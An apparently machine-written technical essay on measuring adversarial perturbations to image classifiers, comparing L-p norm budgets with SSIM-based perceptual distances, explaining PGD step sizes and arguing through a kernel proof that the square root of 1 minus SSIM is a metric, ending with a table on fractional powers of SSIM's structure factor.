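# Adversarial perturbations under SSIM and other perceptual distances: metric properties and attack step sizes

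## Why measure adversarial changes by something other than an L-p norm?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. An attacker who can compute how the classifier's output changes with each pixel can often alter a photograph so that the classifier no longer recognises the stop sign or face in it, though a person would notice no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

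Calling an adversarial change small requires a way to measure its size. Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and count that as an attack. Attackers and defenders therefore fix a distance between images and a budget, ε, which is the largest distance allowed between the original image and the altered one. An altered image counts as an adversarial example if it is within ε of the original and the classifier labels the original correctly but gives the altered image a different label.

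Most research on adversarial perturbations measures the size of a change with an L-p norm, which is computed from the pixel-by-pixel differences alone. The alternative is a perceptual distance, which is designed to follow human judgements of similarity. The best-known formula of this kind is the structural similarity index (SSIM). L-p norms make attacks easy to compute but match human sight poorly, so a perceptual distance should be judged on both how well it matches human sight and how easy it makes attacks to compute.

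### Budgets in L-p norms

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, so a 32 × 32 colour image is a list of 3,072. Write δ for the list of changes that an attack makes. Its L-p norm is

‖δ‖_p = (Σ |δ_i|^p)^(1/p), for p ≥ 1.

With p = 1, the L-p norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is Euclidean length. As p grows, it approaches the largest absolute change, which is the L-infinity norm. Papers on attacks also use L0, the number of entries that change, although it is not strictly a norm because doubling every change does not double the count.

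A budget in one norm does not translate into an equivalent budget in another. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that RobustBench, a widely used public leaderboard for robust classifiers, has two budgets for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each has 3,072 entries. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L-infinity budget lets every entry change by about 3% of the range. If all of them change by that much, the L2 norm of the perturbation is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

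*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) describes two ways to limit the size of an adversarial change. The attacker can reduce the change whenever it grows too large, or add the norm of the change to the objective as a penalty.

### The step and the projection

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard reference attack, cuts the change back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both attack and defence around it. Their starting point is the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss largest, and the defender adjusts the model's parameters θ to keep even that worst loss low:

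min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y its correct label, and the average runs over the data. Fitting a model against the inner maximum in this way is adversarial training. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it by alternating a step and a projection.

The step raises the loss. Near the current image the loss is roughly linear: a small move s changes it by about sᵀg, where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss responds to each pixel. The attacker then asks which move of size α makes sᵀg largest, and the answer depends on the norm that measures size:

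L2: s = α · g / ‖g‖₂

L-infinity: s = α · sign(g)

In L2, the best step follows the gradient and has length α. In L-infinity, each entry can move by up to α independently, so the best step moves every entry by the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign. For a two-pixel image with gradient g = (3, −4), the L2 step is α(0.6, −0.8) and raises the linearised loss by 5α, while the L-infinity step is α(1, −1) and raises it by 7α. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives both formulas and treats the choice of norm as a technicality, except that it determines the search direction. The fast gradient sign method, which is older than PGD, takes a single sign step of full size ε. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

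If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection replaces it with the nearest image inside. For L-infinity, the attacker clips the change in each entry to at most ε in either direction. For L2, the attacker multiplies any change δ longer than ε by ε / ‖δ‖₂. Both rules take almost no computation.

On MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues ran an attack of 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they trained against an attack of 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The steps add up to 0.4 and 14, which is more than the budget in both cases, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget from the original image. They write that they used the sign step because it "makes the choice of the step size simpler".

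Three properties of a norm account for this simplicity, and a perceptual distance is not guaranteed to have any of them. First, scaling a change scales its size by the same factor, ‖cδ‖ = |c| · ‖δ‖. Dividing the gradient by its length and multiplying by α therefore gives a step of size exactly α, and one multiplication shrinks a change that is too large back to size ε. Second, the size of a change does not depend on the image being changed. The distance from x to x + δ is ‖δ‖ for every image x, so one α and one ε can serve for a whole dataset and every iteration. Third, norms obey the triangle inequality, ‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖, so k steps of size α end at most kα from the starting point. Together with scaling, the triangle inequality also makes the allowed set convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed images stays inside it.

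### Similar images far apart, different images close together

This convenience has no bearing on whether the budget captures the right images. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that a small L-p distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for perceptual similarity, so some images that look like the original fall outside the budget and some images within it don't look like the original.

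Two images can look alike without being close in L-p distance, as rotation and translation show. In examples from earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, people still recognise a dog and a horse after the images are rotated and shifted a little, but a classifier labels them a cat and a truck. The altered images are far from the originals pixel by pixel, with at least 3,010 of the 3,072 entries changed, an L2 distance of at least 15.83 out of a maximum of 55.43, and a largest change of at least 0.87 out of 1. Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, add a simpler example, in which a uniform shift in brightness produces a high L-p distance but leaves the image looking much the same. An attack confined to an ordinary L-p budget cannot find such images, and defences trained against L-p attacks do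 not stop them.

Testing sufficiency required experiments on people, so Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 participants in the United States and ran one study each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Separate groups saw different versions of the same images and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a classifier, and a third saw images altered, at a comparable L-p distance, to fool people too. If the groups disagree about what an image shows, the versions are certainly dissimilar; if they agree, the versions are probably similar. The researchers used labels rather than asking how similar two images were because images can be similar in too many ways for the answers to mean much.

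| Limit on the change | Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on images made to fool the classifier | Accuracy on images made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, on average 4–5% of pixels | 75 MNIST digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 distance of 6 | 100 CIFAR-10 images | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 100 CIFAR-10 images | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The most striking result was for L0. A member of the team edited the digits by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average, and participants then read them as other digits with high confidence. For L2 and L-infinity, the team used gradient attacks steered towards low SSIM, which suggests that SSIM carries information about appearance that the two norms lack.

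How far these results generalize depends on the thresholds. In the L-infinity study, even the images meant to fool only the classifier lowered participants' accuracy by 12 points, so a distance of 0.1 was already visible. That distance is about three times RobustBench's 8/255, and the L2 distance of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's 0.5. Sharif and colleagues concede that lower thresholds might be sufficient, though attacks might then find fewer adversarial examples. Their user studies therefore do not show whether sufficiency fails at today's smaller budgets. Necessity still fails at those budgets, because a tighter budget excludes even more of the images that look alike.

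Some L-p norms are worse than others. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. A 3 and a 7 differed in only 63 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 had an L1 distance of 19.9. Under L0, L1 and L2, a noisy copy of a digit was further from the original than a digit of another class was. But the L-infinity distances of those two pairs were 1.0 and 0.996, at or near the maximum, so an L-infinity budget keeps them well apart. Goodfellow warns that uniform noise puts L0 and L1 at a disadvantage and that they do better on other examples, but the comparison helps to explain why L-infinity became the usual choice.

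### SSIM and the axioms of a metric

Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli published SSIM in 2004 as a measure of image quality. For two greyscale images or patches x and y, the usual form is a product of two factors:

SSIM(x, y) = S1 · S2

S1 = (2μ_x μ_y + C1) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C1)

S2 = (2σ_xy + C2) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C2)

Here μ_x and μ_y are the mean pixel values, σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances, and σ_xy is the covariance. S1 compares average brightness. S2 compares what remains after subtracting the means, and is high when the two patches vary by similar amounts and their light and dark parts coincide. The constants C1 and C2 keep the fractions stable when the other terms in the denominators are close to zero. By convention, √C1 is 0.01 times the pixel range and √C2 is 0.03 times the range, so for pixels between 0 and 1, C1 = 0.0001 and C2 = 0.0009. Identical images score 1, and a checkerboard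 compared with its inverse scores close to −1.

The standard procedure, as described in *Understanding SSIM* (2020), centres an 11 × 11 window on each pixel, weights the window's pixels by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, applies the SSIM formula to the window, and averages the results over the image. Some work on attacks instead applies the formula once to the whole image. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) writes the formula this way for greyscale images and averages over the three channels for colour. SSIM values from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

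Subtracting SSIM from 1 turns a similarity into a distance, D = 1 − SSIM. Some authors take the square root as well, d = √(1 − SSIM). Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a distance that satisfies four axioms:

1. The distance is never negative.
2. It is zero only between identical points.
3. It is the same in both directions.
4. Going from x to z directly is never longer than going by way of y, which is the triangle inequality.

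Every norm gives a metric when applied to the difference between two images, but not every metric comes from a norm. The metric axioms do not require that doubling a change doubles its size, or that a change has the same size wherever it is made. A proof that some form of SSIM is a metric would therefore restore only one of the three properties the PGD step relies on. *Understanding SSIM* notes that SSIM's inventors never claimed it was a metric. The axiom in doubt is the triangle inequality.

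D lacks the other two properties entirely. SSIM never falls below −1, so D cannot exceed 2 and cannot keep growing in proportion to the change. D also depends on the original image, as flat grey images show. Their variances are zero, so S2 equals 1 and only S1 affects D. Brightening a black image by 2/255 gives D ≈ 0.38, while brightening a mid-grey image from 128/255 to 130/255 gives D ≈ 0.00012. Both changes have the same L-infinity size and would be hard to see, but D differs by a factor of about 3,000.

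SSIM can distinguish images that L-p norms cannot. Hameed and György show an MNIST digit 3 and two altered versions that both fool the classifier. One comes from the elastic net attack, which keeps the L1 and L2 norms small, and the other from their own attack, which limits SSIM.

| Altered version of the digit | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | SSIM | To a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net attack | 10.95 | 2.69 | 1.0 | 0.39 | nearly unrecognisable |
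| SSIM-limited attack | 10.88 | 2.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 | easy to read as a 3 |

Any L-p budget that allows the ruined digit also allows the legible one, and no sensible budget would allow only the legible one. Hameed and György hand-picked this pair from the images on which the elastic net attack scored lowest in SSIM, and their own attack started from the elastic net attack's result and improved it. The pair shows that images at equal L-p distances can differ greatly in legibility, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

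Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can also score similar images too low and different images too high. The rotated and shifted horse still looks like a horse, but its SSIM with the original is only 0.36, so an SSIM budget excludes it much as an L-p budget does. Pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face swapped in. Copies of the same two originals with uniform noise scored only 0.77 and 0.87, so a threshold loose enough to accept the noisy copies also accepts the wrong animal and the wrong face.

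Combining distances does not fix this. Requiring an attack to satisfy both an L2 limit and an SSIM limit still excludes the shifted horse, and letting it satisfy either one still allows the swapped face. SSIM can also miss colour differences. When a program converts pictures to greyscale before computing SSIM, plainly different colours can score about 0.99, according to *Understanding SSIM*. Computing the index separately for each colour channel avoids that particular error. Sharif and colleagues concluded that researchers should back up any similarity formula with studies of human observers.

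### The default in 2025 and 2026

The criticism has changed evaluation practice very little. Bunzel counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, in four tracks that each set an L-p budget. Three tracks use L-infinity, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (98 models), 8/255 on CIFAR-100 (38 models) and 4/255 on ImageNet (30 models). The fourth uses L2 with a budget of 0.5 (20 models). Newer work on defences also uses L-p norms. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines a perturbation by an L-p ball and describes PGD as the standard reference attack for L-infinity.

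Even critics of current benchmarks tend to keep to L-p norms. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) objects to ranking models at a single ε under a selective choice of norms. When ε was varied on CIFAR-10 under L2, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking, and on ImageNet under L-infinity all ten models moved by at least two. The paper proposes plotting accuracy against the whole range of budgets in L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) goes a little further. It criticises present practice for relying on single L-p norms, among other faults, and its testing tool adds spatial and semantic changes to the usual norms.

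Papers that use SSIM often compute it only after the attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-imaging models, constrains the attacker with an L-infinity limit and uses SSIM only as one of its measures of the resulting images. *DASH* (2025) instead uses SSIM as the attack's constraint, and reports similar results with LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's activations.

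*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) acknowledges that L-p norms are imperfect models of human perception but gives a good reason for using them, which is that each provides a mathematically explicit threat model. Two laboratories that report accuracy at 8/255 in L-infinity mean the same thing by it, but laboratories do not yet agree on what an SSIM of 0.95 means.

Measuring adversarial changes by an L-p norm also leaves open how closely robustness in that norm is related to classifying images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four strong ImageNet classifiers, all trained at 4/255 in L-infinity. The study used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the classifiers would confidently place in different categories, then had 60 participants choose between the two categories for 1,008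 such pictures. On the pictures made using a given classifier, that classifier predicted participants' choices at chance level, between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The pictures came from a search for disagreement, so the chance-level figures overstate the usual gap between models and people. But 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. All of these models were trained under an L-infinity budget, so the comparison does not show whether training under a perceptual budget would have narrowed the gap.

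## Is 1 − SSIM a metric, and is its square root one?

The distance D = 1 − SSIM is not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. Its square root d is a metric for the standard form of SSIM, although two published papers state that it is not. This claim relies on a short proof that treats SSIM as an inner product. An older result turns each of the two factors of SSIM into a metric and gives a close substitute for d.

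### D breaks only the triangle inequality

Within one window, subtracting each factor of SSIM from 1 gives a fraction:

1 − S1 = (μ_x − μ_y)² / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C1)

1 − S2 = (σ_x² + σ_y² − 2σ_xy) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C2)

The numerator of the second fraction is the variance of the difference between the two patches, so neither fraction can be negative. Pixel values are also non-negative, so S1 lies between 0 and 1, S2 lies between −1 and 1, and D is never negative. D equals zero only if both factors equal 1, in which case the patches have the same mean and the same deviations from it, so they are identical. This still holds after averaging over windows, because the average is zero only if every window contributes zero. Swapping x and y does not change either fraction. D therefore satisfies the first three axioms.

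When the constants C1 and C2 are zero, 1 − SSIM violates the triangle inequality for the two-pixel patches (2, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0). Each patch is a multiple of the others, so S1 equals S2 for every pair.

| Pair of patches | S1 and S2 | SSIM | D | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (4, 0) | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.600 |
| (4, 0) and (8, 0) | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.600 |
| (2, 0) and (8, 0) | 0.471 | 0.221 | 0.779 | 0.882 |

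D is 0.36 between the first and second patches and 0.36 between the second and third. These sum to 0.72, which is less than the direct distance of 0.779 between the first and third, so D violates the triangle inequality. The square roots satisfy it for these patches, since 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 is more than 0.882.

Even with the usual constants in SSIM, D = 1 − SSIM violates the triangle inequality. For the patches x = (0.2, 0), y = (0.4, 0) and z = (0.8, 0), with pixels between 0 and 1, D(x, y) ≈ 0.357 and D(y, z) ≈ 0.359. These sum to about 0.716, which is less than D(x, z) ≈ 0.777.

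The violation gets worse as the patches get closer. If their brightness and contrast are in the ratio 1 : 1.1 : 1.21 and the constants are again zero, each leg has D ≈ 0.0090 and the direct distance is about 0.0355. That is 1.96 times the sum of the legs, compared with 1.08 times in the first example. Attacks use small distances, where D departs furthest from the triangle inequality.

D breaks the triangle inequality because it behaves like a squared length. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a ruler, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, which is twice the sum of the squared distances for the two steps, 1 and 1. Mean squared error fails in the same way, and taking its square root fixes the problem. For the close patches above, the square root of D gives two legs of about 0.0950 each. They add up to 0.1900, slightly more than the direct distance of 0.1883. The margin is under 1%, which is normal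 for three points that lie almost in a line. But a few examples cannot prove that the square root of D always satisfies the triangle inequality.

### Each factor of SSIM gives a metric

Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, proved that the root works for each factor on its own. Their motive was optimization: engineers who restore or compress images would like to minimise a perceptual distance, but SSIM lacks most of the convenient properties of mean squared error. They reject the version without the root, because it breaks the triangle inequality, and turn to

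d1 = √(1 − S1) and d2 = √(1 − S2).

Both have the same shape. For two vectors u and v and a constant c ≥ 0, define

ρ(u, v) = ‖u − v‖ / √(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + c).

This is a Euclidean distance divided by a number that grows with the lengths of the two vectors, which Brunet and colleagues call a normalized metric. It gives d1 when u and v are the patch means and c = C1. It gives d2 when u and v are the patches with their means subtracted and c is a multiple of C2 that depends on the number of pixels. *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging* (2020) gives the second case for zero-mean images as D = ‖x − y‖² / (‖x‖² + ‖y‖² + C), where C is C2 times the number of pixels.

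The theorem states that ρ is a metric for every c ≥ 0. Klamkin and Meir had already proved the case c = 0 in 1982. Everything except the triangle inequality is immediate. The triangle inequality is difficult because the distances in it have different denominators. Going through a long intermediate vector w makes the denominators large, so one might expect the two distances through w to add up to less than the direct distance.

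Ptolemy's inequality rules this out. It concerns any four points in Euclidean space and generalises a theorem about quadrilaterals inscribed in a circle. With the origin as the fourth point, it reads

‖u − v‖ · ‖w‖ ≤ ‖u − w‖ · ‖v‖ + ‖w − v‖ · ‖u‖.

Suppose u is no longer than v. We compare the direct distance from u to v with the distance through w in three cases.

1. If w is no longer than u, both denominators on the route are at most the direct one. Each leg of the route is then at least its Euclidean length divided by the direct denominator, and the ordinary triangle inequality finishes the proof.
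2. If w is between u and v in length, the proof needs a convexity argument for numbers on a line. A lemma by Hästö (2002) allows the reduction to a line. It applies in any space that obeys Ptolemy's inequality, provided the denominator increases with the lengths but less than proportionally.
3. If w is longer than v, divide Ptolemy's inequality by ‖w‖ · √(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + c). The left side becomes ρ(u, v). A line of algebra shows that the two terms on the right are at most ρ(u, w) and ρ(w, v).

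The normalized metric ρ is still not a norm, because norms are unbounded. *A Class of Image Metrics Based on the Structural Similarity Quality Index*, a companion paper by the same three researchers, points out that ρ, like D, has an upper limit, which is √2. When c = 0, every nonzero vector is at distance exactly 1 from zero, so a pattern gets no closer to a blank patch as it fades. A positive constant fixes this, so C1 and C2 do more than prevent division by zero.

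### The additive metric

Brunet and colleagues had one metric for brightness and another for structure, and they looked for a way to combine them. Their second theorem covers images that split into perpendicular components, each with its own metric. Taking a norm of the list of those metrics gives a metric on whole images, provided that increasing an entry of the list never decreases the norm. L-p norms meet this condition, with or without positive weights.

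Each component satisfies the triangle inequality, so for any images x, y and z, each entry in the list of distances from x to z is at most the sum of the corresponding entries in the lists from x to y and from y to z. By the condition on the norm, the norm of the x-to-z list is then at most the norm of the sum of the other two lists. The norm's triangle inequality bounds this by the sum of their norms, which proves the triangle inequality for the combined distance.

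An image does split in this way, into a flat image at its mean brightness and a remainder whose mean is zero. Taking the Euclidean norm of d1 and d2 gives the additive metric:

√(d1² + d2²) = √(2 − S1 − S2).

Substituting S1 = 1 − d1² and S2 = 1 − d2² into the product S1 · S2 shows how d differs from it:

d² = d1² + d2² − d1²d2².

The two distances agree exactly when the patches have equal means or equal structure, because the last term is then zero. For the patches (2, 0) and (4, 0), the additive metric is 0.632 and d is 0.6. For (2, 0) and (8, 0), they differ more, at 1.029 and 0.882. Within a window whose SSIM is 0.95, the gap is at most 0.7%, so the choice between them would make little difference to an attacker with a tight budget.

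Brunet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.967 between the additive metric and SSIM on TID2008, a database of 1,700 distorted images with quality ratings from people. The correlation rose to 0.994 on the most common kinds of distortion, and was 0.997 on LIVE, a second database. They explain that noise, blur and compression mostly don't change the local mean, so d1 is close to zero.

They also found that SSIM and the additive metric predicted the human ratings about equally well on LIVE and on the realistic distortions in TID2008. The additive metric did slightly worse on the full TID2008 set, which includes large brightness changes. They suggest that different weights on d1 and d2 might correct this. In the companion paper, they heavily compressed a photograph of a boat and added a brightness ramp from −100/255 to +100/255 across it. Every combination of d1 and d2 they tried detected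 the same errors as SSIM, but none gave brightness and structure the same relative weight as SSIM does.

Multiplying the factors can also make D fall when the images come to differ in a second way. With the usual constants, a faint checkerboard pattern of amplitude 0.05 on mid-grey and its inverse on the same grey have an S1 of 1 and an S2 of about −0.69, so D is 1.69. Darkening the inverse pattern to a mean of 0.05 lowers S1 to 0.20, which pulls the negative product towards zero, and D falls to 1.14 even though the images now differ in mean as well. The additive metric rises instead, from 1.30 to 1.58. The effect needs a negative S2, so it lies far outside the budget of any attack meant to be hard to see, but it explains why the second theorem cannot settle the question about d. The expression √(d1² + d2² − d1²d2²) is not a norm of the pair (d1, d2), and it can decrease when d1 increases.

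### Two published claims that d is not a metric

In *Geodesics of the Structural Similarity index*, Brunet, Vass and colleagues (2012) write that neither 1 − SSIM nor √(1 − SSIM) is a metric, because both violate the triangle inequality, though they recall that the square root does satisfy it for a single factor of SSIM. They argue that without a metric, SSIM cannot be used to study the convergence of algorithms or to bound the distances among several images. They then construct a different metric from the lengths of shortest paths between images.

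In their work on adversarial perturbations, Pochimireddy and colleagues cite Brunet, Vrscay and Wang and repeat the claim that √(1 − SSIM) is not a metric but √(1 − S1) and √(1 − S2) are. They then build their attack on the two factors separately.

Neither paper supports the claim with a counterexample or a proof. The three patches above give a simple counterexample for D, but they satisfy the triangle inequality under d. The claim may have arisen because the theorem on combining metrics covers the additive metric but not d, which does not show that d fails to be a metric.

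Other authors have kept to the cases that the theorems cover. *Theoretical Insights into the Use of Structural Similarity Index In Generative Models* (2020) uses √(1 − SSIM) as a distance on mean-subtracted image blocks, where it coincides with d2, and treats the uncentred version as a good approximation if the means are not very different. Brunet's University of Waterloo thesis, *A Study of the Structural Similarity Image Quality Measure*, states that SSIM "can be transformed into a distance metric". The additive metric is enough to justify that statement.

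### Why d is a metric

The triangle inequality would follow if d were an ordinary straight-line distance in some other space. Suppose a rule φ turned every image x into a list of features φ(x), and SSIM(x, y) were the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y), the sum of the products of matching entries. A similarity function k for which such a rule exists is called a positive semidefinite kernel. Equivalently, for any images x_1, …, x_n and any real numbers c_1, …, c_n, the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs (i, j) is never negative.

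SSIM passes this test, and its features can be written down. The following derivation is assembled from standard theorems. It starts from the common shape of the two factors,

k(u, v) = (2⟨u, v⟩ + C) / (‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + C),

where ⟨u, v⟩ is the inner product. For S1, u and v are the two patch means and C is C1. For S2, the entries of u are the deviations of x's pixels from their mean, each multiplied by the square root of that pixel's weight in the window, and v does the same for y. Then ⟨u, v⟩ is the covariance σ_xy, ‖u‖² is the variance σ_x², and C is C2.

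1. **The numerator is a kernel.** 2⟨u, v⟩ + C is the inner product of the vectors (√2·u, √C) and (√2·v, √C).

2. **One over the denominator is a kernel.** Write a = ‖u‖² + C/2 and b = ‖v‖² + C/2, so that the denominator is a + b. For positive a and b,

   1/(a + b) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t(a+b)) dt = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ta) · e^(−tb) dt.

For each t, the integrand is a function of u times the same function of v. Integrating over t therefore gives an inner product of two vectors with infinitely many entries, one for each t.

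3. **Products of kernels are kernels.** This is Schur's product theorem of 1911. If one kernel has features f_i and another has features g_j, their product has the features f_i·g_j for every pair i, j. Steps 1 and 2 therefore make S1 and S2 kernels, and a second use of the theorem makes S1 · S2 a kernel.

4. **Averages of kernels are kernels.** Scale each window's features by the square root of its share in the average and join the lists end to end. The full index, averaged over windows, is then a kernel on whole images.

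5. **The similarity of an image to itself is 1.** The squared distance between two feature lists is therefore

   ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = SSIM(x, x) + SSIM(y, y) − 2·SSIM(x, y) = 2 − 2·SSIM(x, y).

The right-hand side is 2D, so d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ / √2. Since d is a Euclidean distance divided by a constant, it obeys the triangle inequality. It inherits the other three axioms from D, so it is a metric.

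Step 5 also has a geometric interpretation. Every image becomes a vector of length 1, and SSIM is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. For the three example patches, the angles are 50.2°, 50.2° and 77.2°. D cannot exceed 2 because two vectors can at most point in opposite directions.

Schoenberg showed in 1938 how to obtain a distance from a kernel. *Supervised Learning and Model Analysis with Compositional Data* (Huang, Ailer et al., 2022) gives a full proof. Gower and Legendre (1986) stated the version that applies most directly to SSIM: if a similarity matrix is positive semidefinite and has ones on its diagonal, then the values √(1 − s) are distances between points in Euclidean space.

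The distance d meets a stronger condition than the triangle inequality, one that many metrics fail. Its metric space fits inside a Hilbert space, meaning a Euclidean space that may have infinitely many dimensions, without distorting any distance. Ndaw, Ndour and Ngom (2018), in *The Alpha-Beta-Symmetric Divergence and their Positive Definite Kernels*, quote Schoenberg's theorem on which metric spaces fit in this way. *Hilbert Exclusion* (2016) uses this property to speed up the search for similar items in large collections.

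The proof also gives another proof of Brunet, Vrscay and Wang's theorem on single factors. The first use of Schur's theorem in step 3 shows that S1 and S2 are kernels, and step 5 then shows that d1 and d2 are metrics, without Ptolemy's inequality or a division into cases. The kernel method also extends to the full SSIM, because SSIM is the product of its factors and a product of kernels is a kernel.

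### How far the published literature supports the proof

This result contradicts what Brunet, Vass and colleagues and Pochimireddy and colleagues published about √(1 − SSIM). There seems to be no published proof of it for SSIM itself, or any counterexample. The individual steps of the argument are old and uncontroversial, and very similar arguments have been published in full.

The nearest is in chemistry. *Tanimoto Random Features for Scalable Molecular Machine Learning* (2023) studies a similarity between molecules,

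T(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − x·y),

and proves that √(1 − T) is a metric. The proof sets r = x·y / (‖x‖² + ‖y‖²), which is never larger than ½ in size, and expands T as r + r² + r³ and so on. Each term is a product of kernels, so the sum is a kernel, and the distance follows as in step 5. The quantity r is exactly half of S2 for C2 = 0. The chemistry paper therefore already contains the claim that this factor of SSIM is a kernel, as an intermediate step.

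*Hilbert Exclusion* uses the same kind of fraction for the triangular discrimination, a distance between lists of proportions that adds up terms of the form (v − w)² / (v + w). Each term equals (v + w) − 4vw/(v + w). The first part cancels in Schoenberg's test, so the test only requires vw/(v + w) to be a kernel, and the integral in step 2 shows that it is. The square root of the triangular discrimination is therefore also a metric that fits inside a Hilbert space.

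*Theoretical Insights into the Use of Structural Similarity Index In Generative Models* also comes close to the result, from a different direction. It describes an "SSIM kernel" built by tabulating distances between all pairs of images in a dataset and then centring the table. If SSIM is already a kernel, the table of SSIM values can be used directly.

The proof can be tested numerically by computing SSIM for every pair in a collection of images, arranging the values in a matrix, and finding its smallest eigenvalue. If the proof is correct, that eigenvalue is never negative, apart from rounding error. One clearly negative eigenvalue would refute the proof, and so would three images for which d breaks the triangle inequality.

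### The relaxed triangle inequality for D

Since d is a metric, D cannot violate the triangle inequality by an arbitrary amount. Squaring the inequality for d gives

D(x, z) ≤ (√D(x, y) + √D(y, z))².

The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, so

D(x, z) ≤ 2 · (D(x, y) + D(y, z)).

This is the relaxed triangle inequality with K = 2. No smaller constant works, since patches in the ratio 1 : 1.1 : 1.21 already need K = 1.96, and the required constant approaches 2 as the ratio approaches 1. The factor of two is the worst case and arises only when the legs are equal. With legs of 0.01 and 0.0001, the first inequality limits D(x, z) to 0.0121, while the second allows 0.0202. Adding values of d and squaring the sum therefore gives a tighter bound when several distances must be combined, such as the steps of an attack.

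### Variants of SSIM that the proof does or does not cover

The proof holds for the two-factor form with both exponents equal to 1. The window can have any size and any non-negative weights, and the final average can run over colour channels as well as positions. The proof also covers an index computed once for the whole image.

Some common preprocessing steps weaken the result slightly. Converting images to greyscale can put two that differ only in colour at distance zero. Shrinking them first, as Brunet, Vrscay and Wang did in their experiments on TID2008, can do the same to images that differ only in fine patterns. In both cases d still satisfies the triangle inequality but fails the second axiom, that only identical images are at distance zero. Such a distance is called a semi-metric or pseudometric.

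Clipping a negative SSIM to zero replaces d with the smaller of d and 1, which is still a metric because capping a metric always gives a metric. If either leg of a route through a third image reaches the cap, the two legs sum to at least the cap, which the direct distance cannot exceed. If both legs are below the cap, the original triangle inequality applies. A program may instead clip each window before averaging. The overall distance is then the root of an average of squared metrics, one for each window, which is a metric by the same argument as for the additive metric. The constant K = 2 still holds under both kinds of clipping.

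The general definition of SSIM allows a power on each factor, and the choice of power can affect whether the triangle inequality holds. Whole-number powers of a kernel are also kernels, because they are repeated products of the kernel with itself. Fractional powers need not be kernels, and with a fractional power of S2 the triangle inequality can fail.

A counterexample uses three mid-grey images with fine patterns. The first has a one-pixel checkerboard, the second has one-pixel vertical stripes, and the third, which lies between them, has the sum of the two patterns. All three patterns have a variance of 0.04 after scaling. The images have the same mean, so S1 is 1 for every pair. The checkerboard and the stripes are uncorrelated, so with C2 = 0.0009, S2 is about 0.011 between them. It is about 0.710 between either one and their sum.

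| Power applied to S2 | d from checkerboard to sum | Both legs added | d from checkerboard to stripes | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard SSIM) | 0.538 | 1.076 | 0.994 | holds |
| 0.5 | 0.396 | 0.793 | 0.946 | fails |
| 0.0448 | 0.123 | 0.247 | 0.427 | fails |

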